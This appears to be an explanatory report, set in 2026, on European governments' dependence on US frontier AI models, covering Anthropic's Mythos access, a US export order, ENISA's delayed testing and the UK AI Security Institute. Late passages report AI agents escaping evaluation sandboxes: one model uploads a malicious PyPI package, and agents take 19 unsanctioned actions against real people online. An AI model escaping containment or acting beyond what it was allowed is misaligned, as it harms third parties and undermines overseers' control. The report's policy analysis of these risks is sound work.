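# European governments and their dependence on US frontier AI models: the national-security concerns

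## What European governments depend on, and why it is a security question

European governments rely on a small number of US companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for the most capable AI models. These models write software, analyse documents and find security flaws in computer code. Ministries, armed forces, banks and hospitals have begun to use them, and the authorities that protect those institutions need to know how attackers could use the models. The companies run the models on computers they control and are subject to US law. This dependence became a national-security question in Europe in 2026, first because Anthropic withheld a powerful model from most European authorities, and then because the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users.

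In April 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had to advise the country about an AI model it had never run. Anthropic had just unveiled Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it had found thousands of serious software weaknesses, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. In the news agency dpa's report *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), BSI president Claudia Plattner said that her office had learned from Anthropic's developers how the tool worked, but had not yet been able to test it. She expected upheaval in how organisations handle software flaws, and saw in this "questions of national and European security and sovereignty". The BSI could pass on what Anthropic had told it, but could not find out for itself how often the model succeeded, against which software, or how much skill its user needed.

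### How a developer serves a model, and who can end access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets through training, and software that uses them to turn a request into an answer. The leading US developers normally do not give customers this file. Customers send requests over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs, and receive only the answers. Members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos for cyber defence, also access the model this way. The Next Web reports that they use Anthropic's own interface or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $125 per million received.

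The developer therefore keeps control after the sale. It can change the model version, add filters, slow a customer's service or close the account without touching anything on the customer's premises. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) reports, for example, that Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June 2026, throttled itself when users queried it repeatedly to train a smaller "student" model on its answers. The same note defines a "kill switch" as the immediate remote suspension of a digital service, and warns that having servers on French soil would not prevent such a suspension. The servers might give France some leverage in talks with Washington, but the operator of the service would still be American. By contrast, anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and a copy on a government's own machines keeps running whatever the developer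 decides later.

Both the developer of a hosted model and the developer's home government can withhold access to it. The developer chooses its customers, and even US agencies can be left out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, had no access to Mythos Preview, although some other US agencies were using it. The home government can also block access that the developer has offered. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use Mythos, but on 1 July the European Commission confirmed that the invitation had not led to effective access after the US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). A European agency therefore needs permission from both the developer and the US government. Using the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft does not remove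 the need for US government permission, because those companies are also under US law.

Most European access in 2026 depended on the goodwill of developers, who chose to give officials a model or a briefing that the officials could not have demanded. The BSI's conversations with Anthropic's staff are one example. Assured access would require a law, treaty or contract that limits when either party may withdraw it.

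### Dependence for use, for defence and for knowledge

Governments need frontier models for three purposes, and losing access does different damage in each.

Dependence for use arises when a ministry, an army or a company has built a model into its daily work. After the US order of 12 June 2026, the British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said that the most capable models now go into drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity, and that he expected them to decide who wins wars. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes both men, but neither names a hospital service or a weapon that stopped working. The French AI and Digital Council, though alarmed by the episode, concedes that the most advanced models do not necessarily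 bring significant productivity gains yet. An office that drafts letters and summarises files can probably fall back on a weaker model with little loss, but doing so is more serious for an armed force whose opponent has the stronger one.

For defence, European governments depend on US models to find software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw until the software's maker has repaired it and users have installed the repair. A model that reads code much faster than people do helps whichever side has it first, so most of its value to defenders comes from getting it before attackers do. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the average time to repair a flaw fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI-driven scanning spread, and adds that defenders gain only if their access stays "reliable and uninterrupted". (The figure predates Mythos and describes AI scanning in general.)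 Europe gets part of this benefit indirectly. When Apple or Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in its own product, German users receive the repair too. But neither company has much reason to examine the software that a European tax authority or grid operator wrote for itself, so somebody in Europe has to search that software for flaws.

The BSI depended on access to US models for knowledge about them. An authority that warns the public, supervises banks or enforces safety rules has to know what a particular model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It can't test a different model instead, because a test of one model reveals little about another. Tests also go out of date quickly. When ENISA began testing Mythos 5, it did not have access to the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. However, an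 evaluator has less need for continuous access than a hospital does. A few weeks with each new model, preferably before release and with the safeguards off, would teach it more than a permanent subscription to the public product.

Access that meets one of these needs may not meet the others. Anthropic sold Fable 5 with added safeguards, so a ministry that subscribed to it had a useful tool but learned little about what Mythos could do without those safeguards.

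### Who is responsible in Europe

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so intelligence services, armed forces and agencies such as the BSI answer to 27 separate governments. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can demand information from developers and evaluate their models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supplies expertise and helps national cyber agencies cooperate, but does not command them.

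Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act against the developer of a general-purpose model, but it does so as a market regulator, and the act leaves national security to the member states. National agencies have the security mandate but no comparable power over the developer. The Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reflects this division. It calls Europe's dependence on outside suppliers of digital technology a "core vulnerability", and describes cloud capacity and AI ecosystems as matters of economic and national security "for Member States".

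One European body's access does little for the others. The Next Web expected national governments to want Mythos for their own cyber agencies even after ENISA joined Glasswing, and banks to press for direct access rather than rely on ENISA as a go-between. The United Kingdom is outside the EU and cannot use the AI Act's powers. It has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and makes its own arrangements with developers and the US government.

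### How large the reliance is

Outside suppliers are often said to provide over 80% of the technology the EU uses and 70% of its cloud services. Nolan attributes these figures to the Commission and the European Parliament, but both figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

The earliest traceable source for the 80% figure is Timmers (2022), *Digital Industrial Policy for Europe*, a report for a Brussels think tank. It says that European countries depend on foreign countries for over 80% of digital products, services, infrastructures and intellectual property. The European Commission's *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* (2023) repeated the number without a footnote, though its next sentence, on semiconductors, cites Timmers. The European Parliament's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025) changed "foreign countries" to "non-EU countries"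 and also gave no source beside the claim. The full Parliament's resolution of 22 January 2026 repeats the figure, as the Italian institute IAI notes.

Timmers gives no direct source for the number either, but beside it he prints a chart from the Digital Dependence Index of the University of Bonn, which is its likely origin. Mayer and Lu (2022), in *Digital Autonomy?*, scored 23 countries from 0 (self-sufficient) to 1 (wholly dependent) on data for 2019. Germany and the UK came out at 0.82, France at 0.84 and Italy at 0.86. Each score combines three components:

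- trade in digital goods and services, measured by the share of imports in a country's foreign trade;
- platforms and devices, such as search engines, operating systems and smartphones, measured by the market share of foreign companies;
- patents for digital technologies, measured by the share that foreign firms own.

Germany's score of 0.82 averages different measures, so it does not mean that 82% of German spending on technology goes abroad. The trade component, for example, is imports divided by the sum of imports and exports. In 2019 Germany imported about $104 billion of digital goods and exported about $73 billion, which gives a score of 0.59. This calculation leaves out what German firms made and sold at home. The index also treats any other country as foreign, so a German purchase from the Netherlands counts as dependence, and the index does not support the Parliament's term "non-EU".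 Europe is not unusual by this measure, since 19 of the 23 countries, including Japan and India, scored 0.80 or more, while the United States was the outlier at 0.47.

One component of the index, platforms and devices, is closely relevant here. The large European countries scored 0.98 on it, and their dependence on the United States alone was between 0.83 and 0.89. The data are seven years old and do not cover AI models. The University of Bonn (2026) announced in March that it would revamp the index.

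The 70% figure probably comes from market research. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 70% of the European cloud infrastructure market, in which the UK is one of the two largest national markets. European providers held 15%, down from 29% in 2017, and smaller US and Asian companies held the rest. The 70% figure therefore understates Europe's reliance on outside providers, and 85% is closer. Synergy counts revenue by company, regardless of where the servers are. That is the right way to assess the risk of a cut-off, because an order from Washington binds a US company wherever its servers are.

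The research firm Epoch AI, which Nolan cites, estimates that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Europe's one serious contender in frontier AI, the French company Mistral, sells models that lag behind the American ones. An office that uses a US word processor can switch to a European supplier, at some trouble and expense, but in April 2026 the BSI could learn about Mythos only from its developer.

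### Earlier cut-offs under US sanctions

The US government had interrupted foreigners' digital services before 2026 through sanctions. Sanctions forbid US companies from dealing with a listed government or person, and companies that continue to do so risk heavy penalties. The company then closes the account, often after deciding for itself how broadly the order applies.

In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would suspend its services in Venezuela, citing an executive order that President Trump had signed against the Venezuelan government. Adobe interpreted the order as covering every customer in the country, including private individuals. The French AI and Digital Council says users lost, among other things, the ability to open PDF documents. Later that month Adobe announced that it had obtained a US licence to keep serving customers in Venezuela. The case is better evidence of how broadly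 a cautious company may apply an order than of a lasting loss of service.

The second precedent involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In 2025 the United States sanctioned officials of the court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, no longer has access to digital services from US companies, according to the Council. Press reports in May 2025 said that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never ceased or suspended services to the court, but its denial does not cover Khan's own account or identify who decided to disconnect him. There is good evidence that sanctioned individuals lost services, but not that a US company cut off the court as a whole.

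Both episodes began with a named target, whereas the order of 12 June 2026 shut out all non-US users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in allied and hostile countries alike. The Council calls this unprecedented and sees it as a sign that Washington now treats large language models as strategic assets. It still thinks a broad or lasting cut-off of office software and cloud hosting is unlikely.

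## The EU's wait for access to Claude Mythos, April to September 2026

The EU waited 156 days for access to Mythos. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5. For the first 55 days, EU authorities met with Anthropic but could not use the model. Around 1 June, the company offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. Negotiations over the terms lasted most of the summer, and a US government order interrupted them.

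### A release for selected organisations

Anthropic held the model back because it was so good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview needed no human steering to find nearly all of the flaws it reported. One went undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had repaired all of these flaws by the time of the announcement. Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, and said it needed safeguards to block the most dangerous output of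 such models before it could offer them widely.

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, all of them American: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them, and set aside up to $100 million in free usage. One practical reason to start with these companies was that a repair to Windows or Linux protects users everywhere. But Anthropic also presented the model as a matter of national strategy, writing that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".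 It was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials.

European authorities knew little more than the public did. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that POLITICO contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in the days after the launch, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI could not test the model. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The Commission's AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but did not answer when POLITICO asked whether these talks covered Mythos. heise online's *Anthropic* reports that some authorities had received partial information, and that US government agencies had called in the heads of the most important banks to warn them. In Britain,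 AISI had tested the model and published its findings by 13 April.

Eight agencies are a small sample, and agencies may not want to confirm confidential contacts. But later events support the main finding. On 11 May, 34 days after the launch, the Commission said it had asked for access but still had not received it.

### What officials could not do without the model

BSI president Claudia Plattner, who had linked Mythos to national and European sovereignty, told POLITICO that it was an urgent question whether tools this powerful would ever be available on the open market. If they are not, an authority cannot buy access to study them, and what it can find out depends on whether the developer approves it as a user.

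The most concrete complaint came from Michael Theurer, head of banking supervision at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Becker, 2026) summarises his interview with Reuters, in which he said that banks without the model could not test "which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Running Mythos on its own code gives a bank a list of flaws to repair. Without access, the bank knows only that an attacker with a similar model might find such flaws, and much of the software in European banking is old. Theurer wanted the Commission and European governments to officially ask the company, "or rather the United States", for access. He already assumed in April that Washington had a say, seven weeks before the US government shut out foreign users.

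Theurer's superior, Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel, said at a conference in Rome on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). JPMorganChase competes with European banks, and it could repair its systems with a tool that they lacked. Wider sales could satisfy Nagel's request for equal treatment of companies. Theurer's concern would remain even if no American bank had the model, because attackers might still acquire something like it.

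Not everyone in European finance was alarmed. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get access but he thought it "right that access is limited for now", according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. His view deserves some weight because his bank was apparently among those left out. Several European supervisors told Reuters that they were not overly concerned and were following developments through their existing rules on cyber resilience, according to Starling Insights. The European Central Bank nevertheless called euro-area banks together to discuss the risk, and the euro area's finance ministers joined the demands for access.

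European banks could expect some indirect help. According to Payment Expert (2026), the Glasswing partners' findings would probably reach the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The findings would not cover programs a bank had written for itself.

Anthropic had raised hopes of faster access. On 16 April its head for northern Europe, Pip White, said that British financial institutions would receive the model within the next week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). On 21 April, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that banks elsewhere in Europe would follow within days or weeks, once Anthropic had checked that it could do this securely (The Star, *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). On 19 May, Payment Expert still understood that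 no European institution was in the group with access. The banks had no contract or law they could use to hold Anthropic to these timetables.

### The May hearing and OpenAI's offer

On 6 May, 29 days after the launch, the European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection held a hearing on the cyber risks of Mythos. Anthropic did not attend, saying the invitation had come at short notice. The officials who attended were calmer than many of the politicians. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not expect a "doomsday" for security. He said companies were already successfully using less sophisticated AI models to find and repair their own flaws, and he predicted a few painful years followed by a net benefit.

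Despina Spanou, from the Commission's digital department, told the committee that other models would bring the same problems as Mythos and that Europe should not forget the basics. She pointed to two EU laws. NIS2 sets security duties for organisations in essential sectors, and 21 of the 27 member states had written it into national law. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to build security into connected products, but only from December 2027.

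Anthropic's experience supports de Vries and Spanou. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and repairing them. A hospital that takes months to install a repair gains little from a longer list of flaws. But an authority cannot learn what a particular model can do by improving basic defences. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told the same hearing that her office had analysed Mythos and seen "significant capabilities", yet its talks with Anthropic had not led to access. The office must therefore have relied on what Anthropic and others had published or told it.

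In the week after the hearing, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, offered the Commission access to a cyber version of GPT-5.5. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments. OpenAI also began contacting member states. Its plan covered the AI Office, national governments and companies, and included security briefings by its engineers, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer on 11 May. He said there had also been four or five meetings with Anthropic, but that those talks were at a different stage.

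OpenAI had commercial reasons to be generous while its rival was unpopular in Brussels. Its offer still made Anthropic's caution harder to defend, because the Financial Times later described GPT-5.5 as similar in capability to Mythos, and OpenAI had given it to a larger group of trusted partners. Osborne said that companies like his "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety", but the EU's access to this model also depended on a company's decision to share it.

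### Why Anthropic held back

Anthropic said it restricted access because the model could be misused. A model that finds flaws for a defender will also find them for a thief or a spy, so each additional organisation with access adds to the risk that somebody could abuse the model or steal a login. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers while limiting the risk of leaks and "bureaucratic drag". He said AISI had a proven record, whereas the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

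Law's comparison was fair in May. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, including a safety unit, but The Decoder notes that it had struggled to hire and had left key leadership posts unfilled as recently as the previous autumn. His argument explains why Anthropic went to AISI first. It does less to explain why an authority such as the BSI, which has long handled secret information about software flaws, got conversations but no chance to test the model. The argument is also circular, since a new office can hardly build a record of testing frontier models until developers let it test some.

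The risk of a leak is a reason to keep the number of users small while few other companies have models this capable. In June, Anthropic itself expected many others to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. As they catch up, the restriction will offer less protection and leave defenders outside the programme at a greater disadvantage.

The US government had also opposed wider access so far, on security grounds, according to Schaefer, and TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* says that US officials had recently blocked wider distribution. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament (MEP), said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see. The US government may also have helped others get access. Semafor reports that three Japanese banks received Mythos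 after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The meeting may not have been the reason, but if it was, that would support Theurer's view of where Europe should send its request.

Anthropic could have been worried about leaks, unimpressed by the AI Office and under pressure from Washington at the same time. The published accounts do not show which of these mattered most in April and May.

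### The offer to ENISA and its terms

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. The company told the Commission of its decision that weekend, and on 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The next day Anthropic announced it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with its partners, the US government and others.

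Accounts differed on whether ENISA had access to Mythos. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* listed the agency among the bodies that now had it, and the German Marshall Fund later wrote of an agreement in early June. But an ENISA spokesperson said that Anthropic had offered access and that the two sides were still working out the conditions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Another source at the agency told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that access itself was not yet confirmed.

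One condition was that ENISA have a secure way to use the model. Every new Glasswing member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards. ENISA would not hold a copy of the model, so the danger was that an outsider would get hold of its login, or that a list of flaws would leak before anyone had repaired them.

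Such requirements are more than a pretext. A later incident showed that anyone testing a model like Mythos 5 needs an environment it cannot escape. On 9 September, the day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

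The other known condition concerned Anthropic's access to EU systems. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the negotiators had to settle how far this access would extend when European bodies used Mythos. To search a program for flaws, the model has to read its code, and its answer describes how to break in. If ENISA used it on an EU institution's software, both the code and the list of weaknesses would pass through computers under American control. A developer has reasons to monitor this traffic for misuse, but a European security agency has equally good reasons to keep it private, so a measure that protects one side could easily put the other at risk.

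The Next Web suggested further sticking points, such as whether ENISA could share its findings with member states, which systems it could test and whether it would pay commercial rates, but presented these as likely rather than as reported facts. Techzine made one term of the agreement public, writing that ENISA may use the model only for defence. That restriction suits finding and repairing flaws, but it may hinder tests of how dangerous the model is, because these involve having the model attack something, usually a simulated network. It is unclear whether the agreement counts such tests as defensive.

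### From the US order to ENISA's tests

On 12 June, 11 days after the news of ENISA's invitation, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In Nolan's view, the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. Fable 5 returned to general sale when the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine. On 1 July the Commission said it would "intensify" its discussions with Anthropic, MLex reported.

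Another 72 days passed before the Commission could confirm that ENISA had the model. The order therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the 101 days between offer and confirmation. Washington may have caused more of the delay than that, because the limit on Mythos 5 outlasted the order. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, also reports that the EU and Anthropic argued for months over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. Both Washington's restrictions and this dispute contributed to the delay, but nobody has published enough detail to show how much time each added.

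The Parliament's internal market committee held its hearing with Anthropic on 14 July, 98 days after the launch. It had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy. Anthropic instead sent Donny Greenberg, a technical employee who had joined in April, according to SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*. The Dutch MEP Dirk Gotink said the US order had shown that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had expected, but acknowledged that the EU was trying to catch up with the US in AI. Kim van Sparrentak, also a Dutch MEP, asked what Anthropic was doing to keep people safe in Europe as well as in the US, and to prevent anyone from using the model as a weapon "for geopolitical gain".

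Greenberg answered the technical part of these questions more fully than the political part. He described Project Glasswing and the 10,000 flaws its members had found in a month, and warned that competitors would have similar models within months. On the US order, he said that the past month had made everyone aware of the "additional geopolitical complexity" of the technology, and that Anthropic would work with the US government on a lasting framework that gave customers and governments around the world some predictability. White's account of his answers, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, includes no date for ENISA's access and no promise about future models. Van Sparrentak told POLITICO afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

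Her frustration is understandable, but a different witness may not have changed much of substance. After 12 June even the head of public policy could not have guaranteed Europeans access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic needed the US government's consent. Greenberg acknowledged this by referring to a framework with Washington. Heck could have explained how the company chose its partners and what it wanted from ENISA, and the committee had a right to expect someone with authority on those questions.

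In July the European Commission announced that it would work with ENISA on a "blueprint" for access to advanced AI in cybersecurity, and that ENISA and the Commission's research centre would build a secure platform for tests. Sioli told the hearing that the blueprint would matter for relations with developers, including in "the choice of the trusted users", which Anthropic and the US government had made in April and May. The blueprint is guidance to help European organisations obtain access and does not oblige a developer to accept the users whom the EU trusts. The platform could meet a developer's demand for a secure environment, and Techzine reports that it should be ready by the end of 2026. ENISA began its tests before the platform was due, so Anthropic must have accepted some other arrangement.

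The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 10 September, three months after Mythos 5 was released to selected partners, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The Commission had said in May that it would ensure access, if needed, once it had these powers. It has not said whether the powers influenced Anthropic. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive collaboration", but a spokesman would probably say that whether or not they had.

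ENISA still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards. According to an insider cited by Techzine, AISI did not have 5.1 either, so Anthropic does not seem to have singled out the EU. The Next Web reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration affects the results, because a model with filters that block dangerous requests will look safer than the same model without them.

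OpenAI's models reached ENISA much faster. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because GPT-6 Astra was a released product, Anthropic had never put Mythos on general sale, and the US order of June had applied only to Anthropic's models. Still, it shows that ENISA could start work on a powerful model within days once a developer was willing and the US government did not object.

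### How many European organisations had access

Accounts of Europe's participation in Project Glasswing differ, partly because Anthropic never released a full list of members and partly because reporters used "Europe" to mean different things. Payment Expert understood in May that the group included no European institutions. CPO Magazine wrote that nobody in Europe outside the UK had early access before ENISA's offer. The Financial Times described the first group as "largely" American and said AISI had been the only known non-US member until recently. The Next Web reported on 1 June that British financial institutions had recently joined.

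Most of these statements are consistent if one considers the UK and the EU separately. AISI had the model by mid-April, and some British banks probably received it in the second half of May, later than Anthropic had promised. No reporter identified an EU organisation with access before June. One or more could have been among the 40 unnamed members, but European banking and regulatory officials told Reuters in April that they knew of no European financial institution with access.

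The number of European members rose sharply on 2 June, at least on paper. A person familiar with the expansion told the Financial Times that the new members came from countries including France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. The newspaper also named Euroclear and Swift, two financial networks based in Belgium, as well as NATO and ENISA. If each of the seven countries other than Belgium had at least one new member, the expansion included at least ten European organisations, not counting NATO. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Each had to pass the company's security checks before using the model, so some may not have started by the time of the US order on 12 June.

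| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | Known European access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | None among the 11 named outside partners; more than 40 others unnamed |
| 13 April | 6 | AISI has tested Mythos Preview |
| 1 June | 55 | AISI and some British banks; no known EU organisation |
| 2 June | 56 | Ten or more European organisations invited, including ENISA |
| 12 June | 66 | US order bars all foreign users from Mythos 5 |
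| 30 June | 84 | Order lifted; Mythos 5 open only to approved US organisations |
| 10 September | 156 | ENISA testing Mythos 5, without version 5.1 |

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme's roughly 50 existing members, bringing the total to about 200. White gives the July total as about 150, which is only the number added in June.

### The argument about dependence on goodwill

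Many of the critics objected to more than the delay. Sandro Gozi, another MEP, said that Europe cannot rely on private companies, or on decisions made elsewhere, to understand its own critical vulnerabilities. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told POLITICO in April that he found it deeply concerning that companies and not regulators were deciding how to handle such risks. Both remarks reflect a concern about authorities depending on a developer's goodwill. Because the company decides whether to grant access, officials have a reason not to antagonise it. The company can also choose who tests its model, when they start and which version they see, and each such arrangement becomes the pattern for the next model.

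The case clearly supports the claim that access was discretionary, at least until August. Anthropic met the Commission four or five times without giving it anything to test, missed one hearing and sent a junior witness to another. No EU authority had a power in force to make it do otherwise. From 12 June, the decision was not Anthropic's alone, because the company also needed the US government's consent.

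There is much less evidence that officials held back for fear of losing access. LaCasse noticed that those at the May hearing sounded more measured than reports of frustration in Brussels had suggested, and Schaefer noted that the AI Office and the Commission had not yet used their power to classify a model as a systemic risk. Self-censorship could explain both facts, but so could a sincere belief that Mythos was only part of a larger problem, as Spanou said, and the fact that the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules. In May Regnier also publicly threatened that the Commission would use the office's new powers to obtain Mythos if necessary, and Anthropic made its offer to ENISA a few weeks later. Members of Parliament criticised the company throughout, though they had no access of their own to lose. Officials do have an incentive to be polite, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision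 in this case.

Anthropic's control over the choice of tester, the timing and the version is better documented. AISI tested Mythos Preview about five months before ENISA tested Mythos 5. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, which advises and coordinates, and there is no report that it gave Mythos to the AI Office, which can penalise it. Anthropic may have chosen ENISA because Mythos is a cybersecurity tool and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, though it is also possible that it preferred a tester without powers over it. In May, 30 MEPs from six political groups had asked the Commission to secure access for ENISA. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the choice of version, because by September ENISA was examining a model that Anthropic had already updated.

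The Next Web argues that a voluntary arrangement after five months sets a very different precedent from a regulator using its powers. The next time, a developer can point to ENISA's terms as normal, and officials who accepted them will find it harder to ask for more. That this will become a pattern is still a prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. Mythos 5.1 fits the prediction, because access to the earlier version did not bring access to it. GPT-6 Astra fits less well, because ENISA received that model almost at once, though again by the developer's choice.

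Anthropic changed its terms again on 6 October. It replaced Project Glasswing's single form of membership with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply, and moved existing members to one called Specialized Access. All three levels include Mythos 5.1 and are to include new models as they appear. If Anthropic treats ENISA as an ordinary Glasswing member, the agency should now have the version it lacked in September and should not have to negotiate again for each new model. That would be a considerable improvement on the summer, but it would still depend on Anthropic's decision about its own programme, which the company could revise.

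## National testing: the UK AI Security Institute and its continental counterparts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Britain its own assessment of Claude Mythos Preview six days after the launch. AISI could work that fast because it already had testers, tests ready to run and a relationship with Anthropic. National testing capacity means a state's own staff, computers, secure facilities and test sets for evaluating frontier models. AISI is the oldest body of this kind, so its record is the best evidence of what such capacity can do for a state whose companies do not build the models.

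### How Britain built its institute

AISI, a directorate of the British science and technology ministry, began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and added AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI to the institute's mandate. The OECD calls it the world's first government-backed AI safety body and the model for institutes in six other countries, including France and the United States.

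The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave two reasons for testing models inside government. First, developers test their own models, but to no common standard. Second, only governments can run evaluations that concern national security, because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". For example, a tester has to know the right answer to judge whether a model's advice on making a pathogen would work, and governments have good reason to keep such answers from companies.

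In April 2026 The Decoder put AISI's public funding at £100 million and its technical staff at more than 100. The institute had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can pay above the standard rates, which helps because such researchers could usually earn more at the companies whose models they test. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Both figures are totals with no stated period, so they do not show AISI's annual spending.

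The institute has also relied on a few individuals. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so a finding by AISI's testers could reach Downing Street through one person. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she was stepping back from both full-time posts for personal reasons and becoming vice-chair.

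AISI's secure facilities have failed at least once. The institute tests models with some of their safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet, to find out the worst they could do. In late July 2026 it set AI agents the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed on 4 August that in ten of those runs an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations online. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the agents ran on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and took 19 unsanctioned actions, and that AISI identified no resulting harm.

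AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, but the runs had begun three days earlier. A smaller institute with nobody monitoring outgoing traffic might have first learned of the problem from the victims.

### Access without a legal duty

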